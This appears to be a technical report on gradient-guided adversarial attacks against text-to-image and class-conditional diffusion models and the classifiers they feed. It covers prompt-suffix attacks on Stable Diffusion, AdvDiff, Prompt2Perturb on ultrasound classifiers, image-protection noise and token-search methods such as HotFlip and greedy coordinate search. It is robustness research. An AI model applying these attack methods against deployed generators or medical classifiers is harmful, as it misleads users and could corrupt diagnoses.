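# Gradient-guided attacks on the prompts and labels given to conditional generative models

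## Prompts and labels as inputs to a generator

A conditional generative model makes an image, video or text from a condition, which is an input that specifies what to make. In a text-to-image model the condition is a prompt, a short written description. In a class-conditional model it is a label from a fixed list, such as "otter" or "volcano". A small change to the condition can sometimes move the output far from what the condition appears to describe, and researchers use the model's own gradients to search for such changes. Zhuang, Zhang and Liu (2023) give a harmless example in *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion*, which studies a text-to-image model with openly published weights. They added a meaningless five-character string to the end of the prompt "A snake and a young man" and kept the same random seed. The man disappeared from the image, although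 a person would still read the changed prompt as a request for a snake and a man.

The generator can be written as a function:

$$x = G(z, e(c))$$

Here $c$ is the condition, $e$ is the encoder that turns the condition into numbers, $z$ is the random noise from which generation starts, $G$ is the rest of the model and $x$ is the finished output. An attack on the condition replaces $c$ with a changed version $c'$ and leaves $z$, $e$ and $G$ unchanged, so the attacker does not need to control the model's training or change its weights. Truong, Dang and Le (2024) note in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* that people who cannot modify a diffusion model's parameters can still craft its inputs.

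### From a prompt to an image

Stable Diffusion first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or word fragments from a vocabulary of 49,408 entries. As *STEDiff* (2026) describes, the tokenizer puts a start marker before the prompt and an end marker after it, then adds more end markers until the sequence has 77 tokens. It truncates longer prompts. The text encoder comes from CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match captions with images. The encoder turns the 77 tokens into 77 vectors of 768 numbers each, so for this model $e(c)$ is an array of 59,136 numbers.

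CLIP's text encoder works from left to right, so the vector at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position. A suffix, meaning the tokens or characters that an attack appends to a clean prompt, therefore cannot alter the vectors of the words before it. In the snake example, the vectors for "young" and "man" do not change, and the whole effect has to come from the positions that the suffix occupies and the end markers that follow. *STEDiff* reports that a single end-marker vector is enough to generate an image similar to that of the full prompt, because it has accumulated the meaning of everything before it. *Padding Tone* (2025), however, found that in Stable Diffusion 2 and 3 and in FLUX, another text-to-image model, images generated from the padding positions alone matched the prompt very poorly. The model versions may account for part of the difference, and it remains unclear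 how much of a suffix's effect comes through the padding.

CLIP's developers also trained it for a different purpose. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) notes that CLIP's training concentrates on the end-marker vector as the summary of a text, while Stable Diffusion uses the vectors at all 77 positions, including those that CLIP's training shaped only indirectly. The developers of Stable Diffusion and FLUX kept the text encoder frozen and trained the image generator on its outputs, so any weakness in the encoder carries over unchanged to every generator built on it.

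The vectors reach the image through cross-attention. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), which introduced the design behind Stable Diffusion, gives the operation as

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The queries $Q$ come from the unfinished image, and the keys $K$ and values $V$ come from $e(c)$; $d$ is the dimension of a query vector. For each location in the image, the network compares the query with all 77 keys, converts the results into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the 77 values. Because the total weight is fixed, a suffix token that receives more weight than the end marker it replaced reduces the weight left for other tokens. A suffix could in principle weaken the influence of "man" in this way without changing the vector for that word.

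The unfinished image is a latent, a compressed array that measures 32 by 32 by 4 for a picture of 256 by 256 pixels. Generation starts with pure noise, $z_T = z$. At each step, a network $\epsilon_\theta$ (a U-Net in the earlier versions of Stable Diffusion) estimates the noise in the current latent $z_t$, and the sampler removes part of it. The 2021 paper used 200 such steps for its text-to-image samples. A decoder then converts the final latent $z_0$ into pixels in one pass. Every denoising step takes the same array $e(c)$ as input, so a change to the prompt affects all of them.

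### Classifier-free guidance

One more operation stands between the prompt and the image. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a single network to work both with and without a condition, by replacing the condition with an empty one, $\varnothing$, in a random share of the training examples. During generation the network makes two noise estimates at each step, and the sampler combines them:

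$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,e(c)) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)\big]$$

With $s = 1$, the empty condition cancels out and the sampler follows the conditional estimate. With $s$ above 1, the sampler moves past that estimate, away from the unconditional one. This improves the match with the condition, but *Generative Models* (2026) notes that it also reduces the diversity of the samples. Stable Diffusion's default is $s = 7.5$, according to *LLM-grounded Diffusion* (2023). Ho and Salimans write the formula with a weight $w$, where $s = 1 + w$.

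The formula bears directly on attacks. Suppose that $c'$ replaces $c$ while the latent $z_t$ stays the same. The unconditional terms do not depend on the condition, so the guided estimate changes by

$$s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,e(c')) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,e(c))\big]$$

At the default setting, guidance thus makes the effect of a changed prompt on a single step 7.5 times as large as in unguided sampling. Guidance also strengthens whatever remains of the original request in $e(c')$, so we can't tell from the algebra alone whether a higher setting makes a model easier to attack.

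### From a class label to an image

A class label takes a shorter route. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (2022) introduced the diffusion transformer, or DiT, which replaces the U-Net with a transformer that works on small patches of the latent. Its developers trained it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The label is an integer $k$, and the encoder is a lookup table with one learned vector, the class embedding $E_k$, for each class. An additional learned vector stands for the empty condition that guidance requires. The model adds $E_k$ to a vector $\tau(t)$ that encodes the current denoising step:

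$$v = E_k + \tau(t)$$

In the largest DiT, $v$ has 1,152 numbers. Each block of the transformer passes $v$ through a small layer that computes a scale $\gamma$, a shift $\beta$ and a gate. The scale and the shift modify the block's internal values $h$ after normalisation:

$$\text{AdaLN}(h \mid v) = \gamma(v) \odot \frac{h-\mu(h)}{\sigma(h)} + \beta(v)$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $h$, and $\odot$ multiplies number by number. The gate controls how much of the result the block adds to the main path.

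The DiT paper compared the scale-shift-gate design with cross-attention and with appending the label as an extra token. After 400,000 training steps, the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far the statistics of generated images lie from those of real ones (lower is better), was 19.5 for scale-shift-gate, 26.1 for cross-attention and 35.2 for the extra token. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) presents the scale-shift-gate design as the default. With a label, this design uses one vector to modulate all patches by the same function, whereas cross-attention lets each part of the image draw on different words of a prompt.

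A class label, unlike a text prompt, can't be changed slightly, because a different integer requests a different class. A small change has to be made inside the model, to the vector $E_k$ or to $v$. *A Hidden Semantic Bottleneck in Conditional Embeddings of Diffusion Transformers* (Pham, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined six models of this type and found that the vectors for different classes point in nearly the same direction, which makes it hard to judge what counts as a small change for labels.

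### The attack as an optimisation problem

For prompts and labels alike, the attacker's task has the same general form:

$$\min_{c'}\ \mathbb{E}_z\Big[S\big(G(z,e(c')),\,c\big)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(c,c') \le B$$

$S$ is a score for how well the image matches the clean condition $c$, and $\mathbb{E}_z$ averages it over the starting noise. The distance $d$ measures the size of the change, and $B$ is the budget. A common choice for $S$ is the CLIP score, the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for an image and for a text. Zhuang and colleagues used an encoder-only attack, which leaves the generator out of the problem. They minimised the cosine similarity between $e(c)$ and $e(c')$, assuming that a large enough shift in the encoder's output would also shift the image.

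Studies express the budget in different units:

- **Characters.** The snake example allowed one additional word of up to five characters. This is the easiest limit for a person to check.
- **Tokens.** A search may replace or append a fixed number of tokens. Since one token can be a whole word or a fragment of one, a token budget does not convert neatly into characters.
- **Vector distance.** The attacker moves $e(c)$ or $E_k$ directly by no more than a set amount. The result need not correspond to any text that a person could type.

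None of these limits guarantees that the request stays the same. "Snake" and "stake" differ by one letter, but a model that draws a stake when given "stake" has made no mistake. The definition therefore also has to require that a reader would still understand the changed condition as the same request. No formula in common use captures this requirement, which is the harder part of the definition, and a study that reports only the budget has not checked it.

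An untargeted attack only moves the output away from what the clean prompt describes. A targeted attack removes or adds specific content, ideally leaving everything else unchanged. Terminology varies between papers. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, reserve "targeted" for attempts to obtain prohibited images despite a model's safeguards. Wei, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Diffusion*, call such attempts jailbreaks and distinguish them from adversarial attacks, which aim for an incorrect result. This report covers attacks that aim for an incorrect result.

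### Gradients, access and seeds

A gradient measures how much the score would change if each input number were increased slightly. For a prompt in Stable Diffusion, one backward calculation through the encoder gives all of these rates, whereas trial and error would need a separate run for each number. Words are discrete, however, so the attacker still has to convert a favourable direction among vectors into actual tokens. A gradient of the image itself takes much more computation, because the calculation also has to pass back through the denoising steps. Two of the three search methods that Zhuang and colleagues tried needed only the value of the score, not its gradient.

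Wei and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With white-box access, the attacker has the weights and the code, as is normal for open models. With black-box access, the attacker sees only finished images. Grey-box access falls between the two and gives the attacker the intermediate result of each denoising step. Encoder-only attacks do not fit neatly into these levels because they require the text encoder's weights but nothing from the generator. This requirement is easy to meet in practice. *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive*, a teaching notebook, loads the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 as a separate component from a public address. Attacks without weights can require many runs of the image model, and Zhuang and colleagues cite an earlier black-box method that needed 10,000 for each attack.

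Whatever access an attacker has to the model, comparing two outputs means little unless both were generated from the same noise. A clean prompt gives a different picture for every $z$, so if a man disappears when both the prompt and the noise change, the new noise may be the cause. Researchers therefore fix the seed, the number from which the computer derives the noise. This is also common outside security research. Keras' *A walk through latent space with Stable Diffusion* keeps the noise constant to make neighbouring images comparable, and the DiT paper compared its models using the same starting noise and the same noise during sampling.

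A result from one fixed seed supports a claim about only one pair of images. Zhang and colleagues note that Stable Diffusion often has trouble with prompts that name several objects. Given "a snake and a young man", the model may therefore omit the man for some seeds even without an attack. To show that a suffix removes him, an experiment needs to compare how often he is missing with and without the suffix across many seeds.

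### Who could change a condition

In the experiments, the researcher usually writes the clean prompt, changes it and inspects the result. Zhuang and colleagues assume that an adversary can add a word to somebody's prompt, but do not model how. An adversary could take advantage of the fact that people copy prompts from public collections, applications insert users' words into longer templates, and some services use software to rewrite short requests before they reach the generator. In each case, the person who wants the picture may not read the final prompt closely, or at all.

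| Who changes the condition | What they need | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher or developer with an open model | All weights | Studied |
| An outsider with the published text encoder | Encoder weights only | Studied, by Zhuang and colleagues among others |
| An outsider who can only request images | Many queries | Studied, with typing errors and look-alike characters, as Zhang and colleagues describe |
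| The author of a shared prompt | A reader who copies it unchecked | Conceivable |
| The author of a template | Control of the text around the user's words | Conceivable |
| Whoever controls prompt-rewriting software | Control of the final wording | Conceivable |
| Someone who alters class vectors in a running model | Access to the model's internals | Conceivable as an attack; Pham and colleagues altered such vectors to study them |

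Visibility limits the first conceivable route. Zhang and colleagues criticise existing attacks because the added noise is easy to detect, and a nonsense word at the end of a six-word prompt stands out. It would be less noticeable in a long template that the user never sees. The last route is a weak threat because a person who can edit vectors inside a running model could probably also replace the model.

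These searches are useful to developers even when there is no attacker. Zhang and colleagues describe untargeted attacks mainly as a way to find robustness faults, and they observe that writing difficult prompts by hand is too slow for systematic testing. An automated search can try far more candidates and may find failures that no tester would think to look for. Because it looks for the worst case within its budget, a successful search proves that a failure exists but doesn't show how often ordinary users would encounter it. Measuring that frequency requires a sample of the prompts people actually write.

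## Attacking the input compared with attacking the output

In the snake example, a changed prompt led to a picture that anyone would call wrong. In an older line of research, the picture is right, but a second system misidentifies it. In *AdvDiff*, for instance, Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023) generated pictures of mushrooms that were meant to look like mushrooms to a person while an image classifier assigned them to another class. Both kinds of attack use gradients and can run on the same diffusion model, so it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other.

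Let $H$ stand for what a person understands a text to ask for, or sees in an image, and let $f(x)$ be the label that a classifier gives to image $x$. An attack on the condition needs

$$H(c') = H(c) \quad\text{and}\quad H\big(G(z,e(c'))\big) \neq H(c)$$

An output attack on a picture of class $y$ needs

$$H(x') = y \quad\text{and}\quad f(x') \neq y$$

| | Attack on the condition | Output attack |
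|---|---|---|
| What the attacker alters | The prompt, the label or another condition | The finished image, or the process that produces it |
| What must stay constant | What a person understands the condition to ask for | What a person sees in the image |
| Who is misled | The generator, so the user gets the wrong picture | A classifier or detector |
| Path of the gradient | From a score on the encoder's vectors or on the image, back to the condition | From the classifier's output, back to the pixels or latents |
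| Where a defence can act | The prompt, the text encoder, the generator, or a comparison of the image with the clean prompt | The image before classification, or the classifier's training |

Defences against output attacks do not work against input attacks. A picture that shows a snake and no man contains no hidden noise for a filter to remove, and retraining a classifier that reports "snake" would not help, because that label is correct. Some attacks on prompts do send a gradient from an image classifier back to the words, but they rely on the classifier to label the picture correctly, whereas an output attack tries to make it mislabel the picture.

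### Noise with a maximum size

The classic output attack adds noise to a finished picture and limits how far any pixel can move. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so the common limit of 8/255 allows a change of eight levels. Lei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more transferable adversarial attack in black-box manner*, write one step of the search as

$$\delta^{(i+1)} = \mathcal{P}_\gamma\Big(\delta^{(i)} + \eta\,\text{sign}\,\nabla_{\delta^{(i)}}\mathcal{L}\Big)$$

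Here $\delta$ is the noise, $\eta$ is the step size and $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss that grows as the classifier becomes less sure of the true label. In this procedure, called projected gradient descent (PGD), the attacker uses the gradient to find whether raising or lowering each pixel increases the loss, then moves every pixel one small step in that direction. The projection $\mathcal{P}_\gamma$ then cuts back any change beyond the limit $\gamma$. Lei and colleagues take the loss from a classifier trained on noisy images, so that the noise also works against models whose weights the attacker does not have.

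A small limit on pixel change makes it likely that a person still sees the same thing, but it also narrows the range of attacks that defenders must handle. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) names three countermeasures: smoothing the image before classification, training the classifier on attacked images (adversarial training), and certifying a classifier against all noise up to a given size. Researchers therefore turned to "unrestricted" adversarial examples, which have no limit on pixel change. Under *SCOOTER*'s definition, most annotators must give the altered image the same label as the original, the classifier must give it a different one, and people must not rate it as noticeably more modified than the original.

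### Generators trained to fool a classifier

Before diffusion models, the usual source of unrestricted examples was a class-conditional generative adversarial network, or GAN. In a GAN, a generator learns to make images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. Tsai (2018), in *Customizing an Adversarial Example Generator with Class-Conditional GANs*, attached a frozen classifier to the generator and added a penalty only for images that the classifier did not yet mislabel as the attacker wanted. Without that restriction, the images began to resemble the wrong class. For example, handwritten ones and sevens meant to be classified as twos developed spots at the top and bottom.

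Tsai's generator fooled a hardened digit classifier in 64.2% of cases, while the best bounded-noise attack on the same public challenge succeeded in 10.38%. The comparison is uneven, as Tsai acknowledges, because the challenge limited how much the noise could change each pixel and the generator had no such limit.

In *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned a GAN that already made realistic digits to fool a classifier. When they instead trained for both realism and fooling the classifier from scratch, the gradients for the two goals came to point in nearly opposite directions. Starting from a trained generator reduced this conflict, and so did applying the fooling loss in only a random share of the training steps.

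Crowd workers also labelled images that had fooled a robust classifier. For the untargeted attack, their label matched the intended digit 80% of the time. In the other 20% of cases, the classifier's answer may have been defensible. In a second test, workers tried to pick the generated digit out of ten images. They picked the wrong image about half the time, compared with the 90% expected if the generated images were perfectly realistic.

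Adversarial training did not stop this attack. In each round, Dunn and colleagues added 80,000 generated images to the classifier's training data, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the GAN against the improved classifier. Even after 30 rounds, the new copy could still generate images that fooled the classifier. On the larger ImageNet dataset, however, fine-tuning reduced image quality, typically lowering BigGAN's Inception Score (higher is better) from 70 to 12.

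These generators take a class label as input, but the attacker changes the generator's weights and leaves the label unaltered. The label is the correct answer used to judge whether the classifier has made a mistake. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that Beerens and colleagues later showed something similar for diffusion models, where poisoned training data can produce a model that makes adversarial images without further steering.

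### Steering a diffusion model

AdvDiff leaves the diffusion model's weights alone and intervenes while the model generates. The sampler works with the true label $y$ and classifier-free guidance as usual. After each denoising step, the attack nudges the partly finished sample towards a wrong label $y_a$:

$$x^{*}_{t-1} = x_{t-1} + \sigma_t^2\,\lambda\,\nabla_{x_{t-1}} \log p_f(y_a \mid x_{t-1})$$

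The probability $p_f$ comes from the classifier under attack, $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the sampler's noise at that step, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the nudge. The formula follows from Bayes' rule. An ordinary sampler draws the next sample from a normal distribution. Dai and colleagues multiply that distribution by the classifier's probability for $y_a$ and approximate the logarithm of this probability as linear near the mean. The product is then a normal distribution whose mean is shifted by $\sigma_t^2$ times the gradient.

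A second adjustment changes the starting noise, $x_T$. After generating an image, the attack computes the classifier's gradient on it, adds a multiple of that gradient to $x_T$ and generates again, for up to five rounds on ImageNet. Neither adjustment backpropagates through the denoising steps, which helps explain why the method took 9.2 seconds while two earlier diffusion-based attacks took 28.2 and 38.6. The nudges have little effect early in sampling because an ordinary classifier cannot reliably classify a very noisy image.

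AdvDiff holds the label fixed and changes the noise and the latents, which is the reverse of what an attack on a prompt does.

Against ResNet50, a standard ImageNet classifier, AdvDiff succeeded 99.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for AutoAttack, a collection of bounded-noise attacks. The gap was wider against defences. DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and has a diffusion model remove it, cut AdvDiff's success rate to 41.6% and AutoAttack's to 22.2%. Against an adversarially trained classifier, the rates were 92.4% and 56.2%. AdvDiff's images had a Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) of 16.2, compared with 12.3 for the same model without an attack. AdvDiff's success depended heavily on having the right classifier, since only 20.5% of the images it made for ResNet50 also fooled the related ResNet-152.

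Those success rates depend only on the classifier's output. Dai and colleagues criticise GAN-based attacks for often producing pictures of the wrong class, which a classifier then labels correctly, but their own main evidence on this point is automatic quality scores. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) notes that attacks in a model's latent space often have difficulty preserving the original image's content. Fazlija and colleagues tested six unrestricted attacks, three of them diffusion-based, on 346 people and found that none produced imperceptible changes. Their definition requires an original image for comparison, so the result does not apply directly to pictures that AdvDiff generates from scratch.

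Other methods have since used the same approach. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, groups AdvDiff with other methods that use a classifier to guide sampling. *ScoreAdv* (2025) also takes an ordinary denoising step and then shifts the result using the target model's gradient.

### Changing the text vectors to fool a classifier

The division becomes less obvious when an attack works through the text side of the generator and aims at a classifier. Medghalchi, Heidari and colleagues, in *Prompt2Perturb (P2P)*, presented such a method at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2025. The classifiers under attack sort breast ultrasound images into classes such as benign and malignant. The attack starts from a real ultrasound image, a short prompt that names the diagnosis, and Stable Diffusion 1.4. It then repeats the following steps 500 times:

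1. Convert the ultrasound image to a latent and add noise to it, up to a random point within the first 50 noise steps.
2. Let the U-Net estimate that noise with the prompt's vectors as its condition, and compute an estimate of the clean latent in one step.
3. Decode the latent into an image and pass it to the classifier.
4. Send the gradient back through the classifier, the decoder and the U-Net, and update the text encoder.

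Of all the images produced on the way, the method keeps the one closest to the original in pixel values. The loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\kappa\,\text{CE}\big(f(x'),y\big) + \big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,C)\big\|^2$$

CE is the cross-entropy, which is high when the classifier gives the true label $y$ a low probability, and $\kappa$ is a large constant. Minimising this part of the loss therefore pushes the classifier towards a wrong answer. The other part compares the noise $\epsilon$ that the method added with the U-Net's estimate of it under the text vectors $C$, and is meant to keep the image faithful to the original.

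Medghalchi and colleagues describe their method as directly updating text embeddings, the vectors that represent the prompt. However, their published algorithm updates the text encoder's weights, so the encoder $e$ changes while the prompt $c$ stays the same. No term in the loss limits how far the vectors can move. An attacker who could only type a prompt could not use this method.

The experiments used three datasets, with 780, 1,875 and 163 images, and three classifiers for each dataset. The strongest competing method was Diff-PGD, which builds a diffusion model into the PGD search.

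| Dataset | Classifier | Success, P2P | Success, Diff-PGD | FID, P2P | FID, Diff-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUSI | DenseNet121 | 98% | 100% | 45.8 | 111.0 |
| BUSI | ResNet34 | 97% | 100% | 43.0 | 117.5 |
| BUSI | SqueezeNet1.1 | 96% | 74% | 47.6 | 79.5 |
| BUS-BRA | DenseNet121 | 94% | 100% | 38.0 | 90.5 |
| BUS-BRA | ResNet34 | 93% | 100% | 44.1 | 100.2 |
| BUS-BRA | SqueezeNet1.1 | 74% | 75% | 58.6 | 89.5 |
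| UDIAT | DenseNet121 | 86% | 100% | 27.2 | 81.3 |
| UDIAT | ResNet34 | 97% | 100% | 20.3 | 80.9 |
| UDIAT | SqueezeNet1.1 | 76% | 77% | 23.5 | 32.5 |

Prompt2Perturb fooled the classifier less often than Diff-PGD in eight of the nine pairings, but its images stayed statistically closer to real ultrasound in all nine. Part of that advantage may come from running Diff-PGD with the settings its developers chose for ImageNet photographs. The noise-matching part of the loss made little measurable difference. Without it, success on BUSI with ResNet34 was 96% instead of 97%, although Medghalchi and colleagues show an example with more visible streaks. Limiting the noise to 20 steps cut the time per image from 178 to 98 seconds and lowered success to 83%.

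In an output attack, the altered image must still show the original diagnosis for the classifier to be wrong. Medghalchi and colleagues leave this central requirement untested, because they report no ratings by clinicians. General measures of image similarity cannot show whether a small change at the edge of a lesion would matter to a radiologist.

*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that does limit how much the text vectors change. Instead of using the classifier's gradients, it tries small random shifts of the prompt's vectors at each denoising step, measures how the classifier's probabilities respond, and then moves every number up or down by the same fixed amount $\eta_c$. A separate search alters the latent as well. Adding the search over text vectors lowered the classifiers' accuracy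 by a further 5.9 to 24.6 percentage points and raised FID by at most 0.7. Although this method changes the condition, it fails if the picture's meaning changes, whereas an attack on a prompt succeeds only if that meaning changes.

### When the condition is an image

Many generators also accept pictures as conditions, such as a few paintings to imitate or a photograph to animate. Adding bounded noise to such a picture looks just like an output attack, with the same limit of 8/255, but the noise disrupts the generator itself. In most of this work, the "attacker" owns the picture and wants to make it useless to anyone who feeds it to a model without permission.

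Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Example Does Good*, developed a method called AdvDM for paintings. They divide the process it targets into a condition stage, in which software extracts features from the pictures, and a generation stage, in which the model makes new images from those features. In their main test, the condition stage was textual inversion, which learns a new word vector from a handful of pictures. AdvDM changes the pixels to increase the diffusion model's training loss, the error in its noise estimates, so that the model no longer recognizes the picture as a normal image. Prompt2Perturb instead lowers the same kind of error to keep an image faithful. Each of AdvDM's 40 steps samples fresh noise and moves every pixel by 1/255, up to a total of 8/255.

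In one experiment, Liang and colleagues applied textual inversion to 100 pictures of aeroplanes and generated 1,000 new images from what it learned. FID rose from 54.0 without protection to 54.5 at a limit of 2/255, 116.8 at 4/255 and 186.1 at 8/255. Precision, another measure of how closely the generated images resemble the training pictures, had already fallen from 0.66 to 0.30 at 2/255. JPEG compression undid little of the protection, while sharpening the images by super-resolution undid more.

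In *Anti-Prompt*, Song, Lee and colleagues (2026) protect photographs against models that turn an image and a text prompt into a video. They noticed that several such models produce distorted, unstable videos when the prompt is missing, and designed noise that has a similar effect while the prompt is present. They optimise the noise to weaken the connections from the video to the text and strengthen those that involve only visual information. In CogVideoX, one of the two models tested, text and image compete for a fixed total of attention, so strengthening one weakens the other. A third term in the loss pushes the photograph's encoding towards that of a black image. Noise on one condition can thus reduce the influence of another, unchanged condition.

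A vision-language model rated the videos from 1 to 5 for coherence. The noise lowered the average for CogVideoX from 4.58 to 3.25, and from 4.38 to 2.99 with prompts it wasn't designed for. Noise computed on the other model, LTX-Video, transferred only weakly to CogVideoX, where the average was 4.15. In a blind comparison with unprotected videos and those from an earlier protection method, people chose the Anti-Prompt version as the worst 79.1% of the time. They judged only the videos, so the claim that the noise in the photograph is invisible rests on automatic measures.

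The search differs from one over text prompts mainly because pixels are continuous, so the attacker can apply a gradient step directly and clip the result. Limiting changes to pixels also preserves a picture's appearance more reliably than limiting changes to characters preserves a prompt's meaning. Lei and colleagues report that their noise, which they designed to fool classifiers, also disrupts diffusion-based image editing. The same altered picture can therefore be used in either kind of attack, depending on the system that receives it.

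### Telling the two apart

Two facts are enough to classify a study: which object the attacker perturbs, and which model or person must misread which object for the attack to succeed. The second determines the type of attack.

| Case | Object perturbed | Reading that must fail | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix on a text prompt | The prompt | The generator's reading of the prompt | Condition |
| Bounded noise against a classifier | A finished image | The classifier's reading of that image | Output |
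| GAN trained to fool a classifier | The generator's weights | The classifier's reading of the generated image | Output |
| AdvDiff | Starting noise and latents | The classifier's reading of the generated image | Output |
| Prompt2Perturb | The text encoder, and so the text vectors | The classifier's reading of the ultrasound image | Output |
| AdvDM | Pictures supplied as input | The generator's reading of those pictures | Condition, continuous |
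| Anti-Prompt | A photograph supplied as input | The generator's reading of the photograph and prompt together | Condition, continuous |

The same questions can expose a mistaken result. Suppose a changed prompt lowers the picture's CLIP score, and a researcher counts this as a successful attack on the condition. If people still see a snake and a young man in the picture, the generator produced the requested content and CLIP scored it incorrectly, so the search has accidentally found an output attack.

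## How gradients choose new words

An attacker can apply a gradient step directly to pixels, but not to the words of a prompt. The text encoder begins by looking up each token in a table, which in the first version of Stable Diffusion holds one vector of 768 numbers for each of 49,408 tokens. Let $u$ be the vector of the token the attacker wants to replace, and let $\mathcal{L}$ be the loss, the score the attacker wants to lower. In an encoder-only attack, the loss could be the text similarity, the cosine similarity between the encoder's vectors for the clean and the changed prompt. A short move against the gradient $g = \partial\mathcal{L}/\partial u$ lowers the loss, but the resulting vector almost never matches one in the table, so it does not correspond to a token the attacker could type.

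Trying every suffix is not feasible, because five free positions allow $49{,}408^5$, or about $3 \times 10^{23}$, suffixes. Testing a million per second would take more than nine billion years. Attackers avoid this search in three ways: they use the gradient to shortlist real tokens, learn a probability for every token, or let the vectors move freely and repeatedly look up the nearest real tokens.

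### Estimating the effect of a replacement

The shortlist method comes from attacks on text classifiers. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, write each token as a one-hot vector $o$, a list with a 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary and a 0 everywhere else. Replacing token $a$ with token $b$ subtracts 1 at one place and adds 1 at another, so the estimated change in the loss is the difference between two entries of the gradient:

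$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial o_b} - \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial o_a} = g\cdot(u_b - u_a)$$

The right-hand side follows because the encoder gets $u$ by multiplying the one-hot vector by the table. One forward and one backward pass through the model give $g$. A single matrix multiplication, with about 38 million products, then scores the whole vocabulary for one position. Computing the exact values would take 49,407 runs of the encoder.

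The estimate treats the loss as a sloping plane. That is accurate close to $u$, but a replacement jumps all the way to another token, and the loss may curve on the way. A toy case with two numbers per token shows what can go wrong. Take

$$\mathcal{L}(x,y) = 0.25x^2 - y + 1.2y^2$$

and let the current token, A, lie at $(1,0)$. Its loss is 0.25 and the gradient there is $(0.5, -1)$. The vocabulary has three other tokens:

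| Token | Position | Linear estimate of the change | True change | Loss after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | (0, 1) | −1.5 | −0.05 | 0.20 |
| C | (2, 1) | −0.5 | +0.95 | 1.20 |
| D | (1, 0.5) | −0.5 | −0.20 | 0.05 |

The estimate ranks B far ahead of C and D, although B barely lowers the loss. It rates C and D equally, although C raises the loss a lot and D lowers it the most. The estimate leaves out the curvature, which adds 1.45 to the loss for B and C but only 0.30 for D, because D is closer to A.

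Later methods therefore use the estimate only to pick candidates and then run the model on each one. AutoPrompt, a method from 2020 for language models, did this at every position of the prompt. Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, point out that the extra runs soon make it expensive. Greedy coordinate search, which other researchers developed in 2023 for attacks on language models, checks a random sample of the candidates instead. Shahgir, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Bias in Text-to-Image Generation with Adversarial Attacks*, adapted it to Stable Diffusion's text encoder. Their loss falls as the encoder's vectors move away from those of the clean prompt and towards those of a chosen target prompt. The search goes as follows:

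1. Compute the gradient at every position of the suffix.
2. For each position, list the $k$ tokens with the lowest estimated loss.
3. Make $B$ copies of the prompt. In each copy, pick one position at random and fill it with a random token from that position's list.
4. Run the encoder on all the copies and keep the one with the lowest exact loss.
5. Repeat $T$ times.

With $B = 512$ and $T = 100$, one attack takes 100 gradients and 51,200 exact evaluations. In the toy case, step 4 would choose candidate D over candidate B if D were on the shortlist. A shortlist of two would include D only if its tie with C were broken in D's favour.

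How much the gradient contributes is less clear once a search has hundreds of exact checks per step. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) compared greedy coordinate search with a version that draws its replacements at random. Both searches tried to recover prompts from pictures made with Stable Diffusion 2.1 by maximising CLIP's similarity between the prompt and the picture. Both came close to their best result within about 25 of 3,000 steps, improved little afterwards and ended up at a similar level. Williams and colleagues leave the cause open. Tokens may lie too far apart for the linear estimate to rank them well, as in the toy case, but the experiment doesn't test this. It also doesn't involve attacks, where the gradient may be more or less useful.

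### Changing one token or several

A suffix usually needs several new tokens, but the estimate for each one holds only while the others stay the same, so adding the estimates ignores how one replacement changes the effect of the next. To account for this, Ebrahimi and colleagues recomputed the gradient after every change. They also used a beam search, which keeps the $b$ most promising partial solutions at each step instead of one. Making $r$ changes this way takes on the order of $br$ forward and backward passes. For five changes in a five-token suffix with $b = 10$, that is about 50 of each, while checking every possible replacement exactly would take about 12 million forward passes.

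To generate attacks quickly for training a classifier, they applied all the best changes at once after a single backward pass. Training on these attacks lowered the success rate of the full beam search from 98.2% to 69.3%. They attribute much of the classifier's remaining weakness to the beam search being a stronger attack than the faster one used in training.

Shahgir and colleagues also tried changing several tokens per step. They started by replacing the whole suffix, then gradually lowered the probability of replacing each token to 25%. For a five-token suffix and 100 steps, they replaced an average of 2.5 tokens halfway through and 1.25 from step 75 onwards. They expected multi-token changes to suit CLIP because its text encoder is less sensitive to word order and grammar than a large language model, so the effects of individual tokens should depend less on one another. Changing several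 tokens per step did slightly better than changing one with the same budget.

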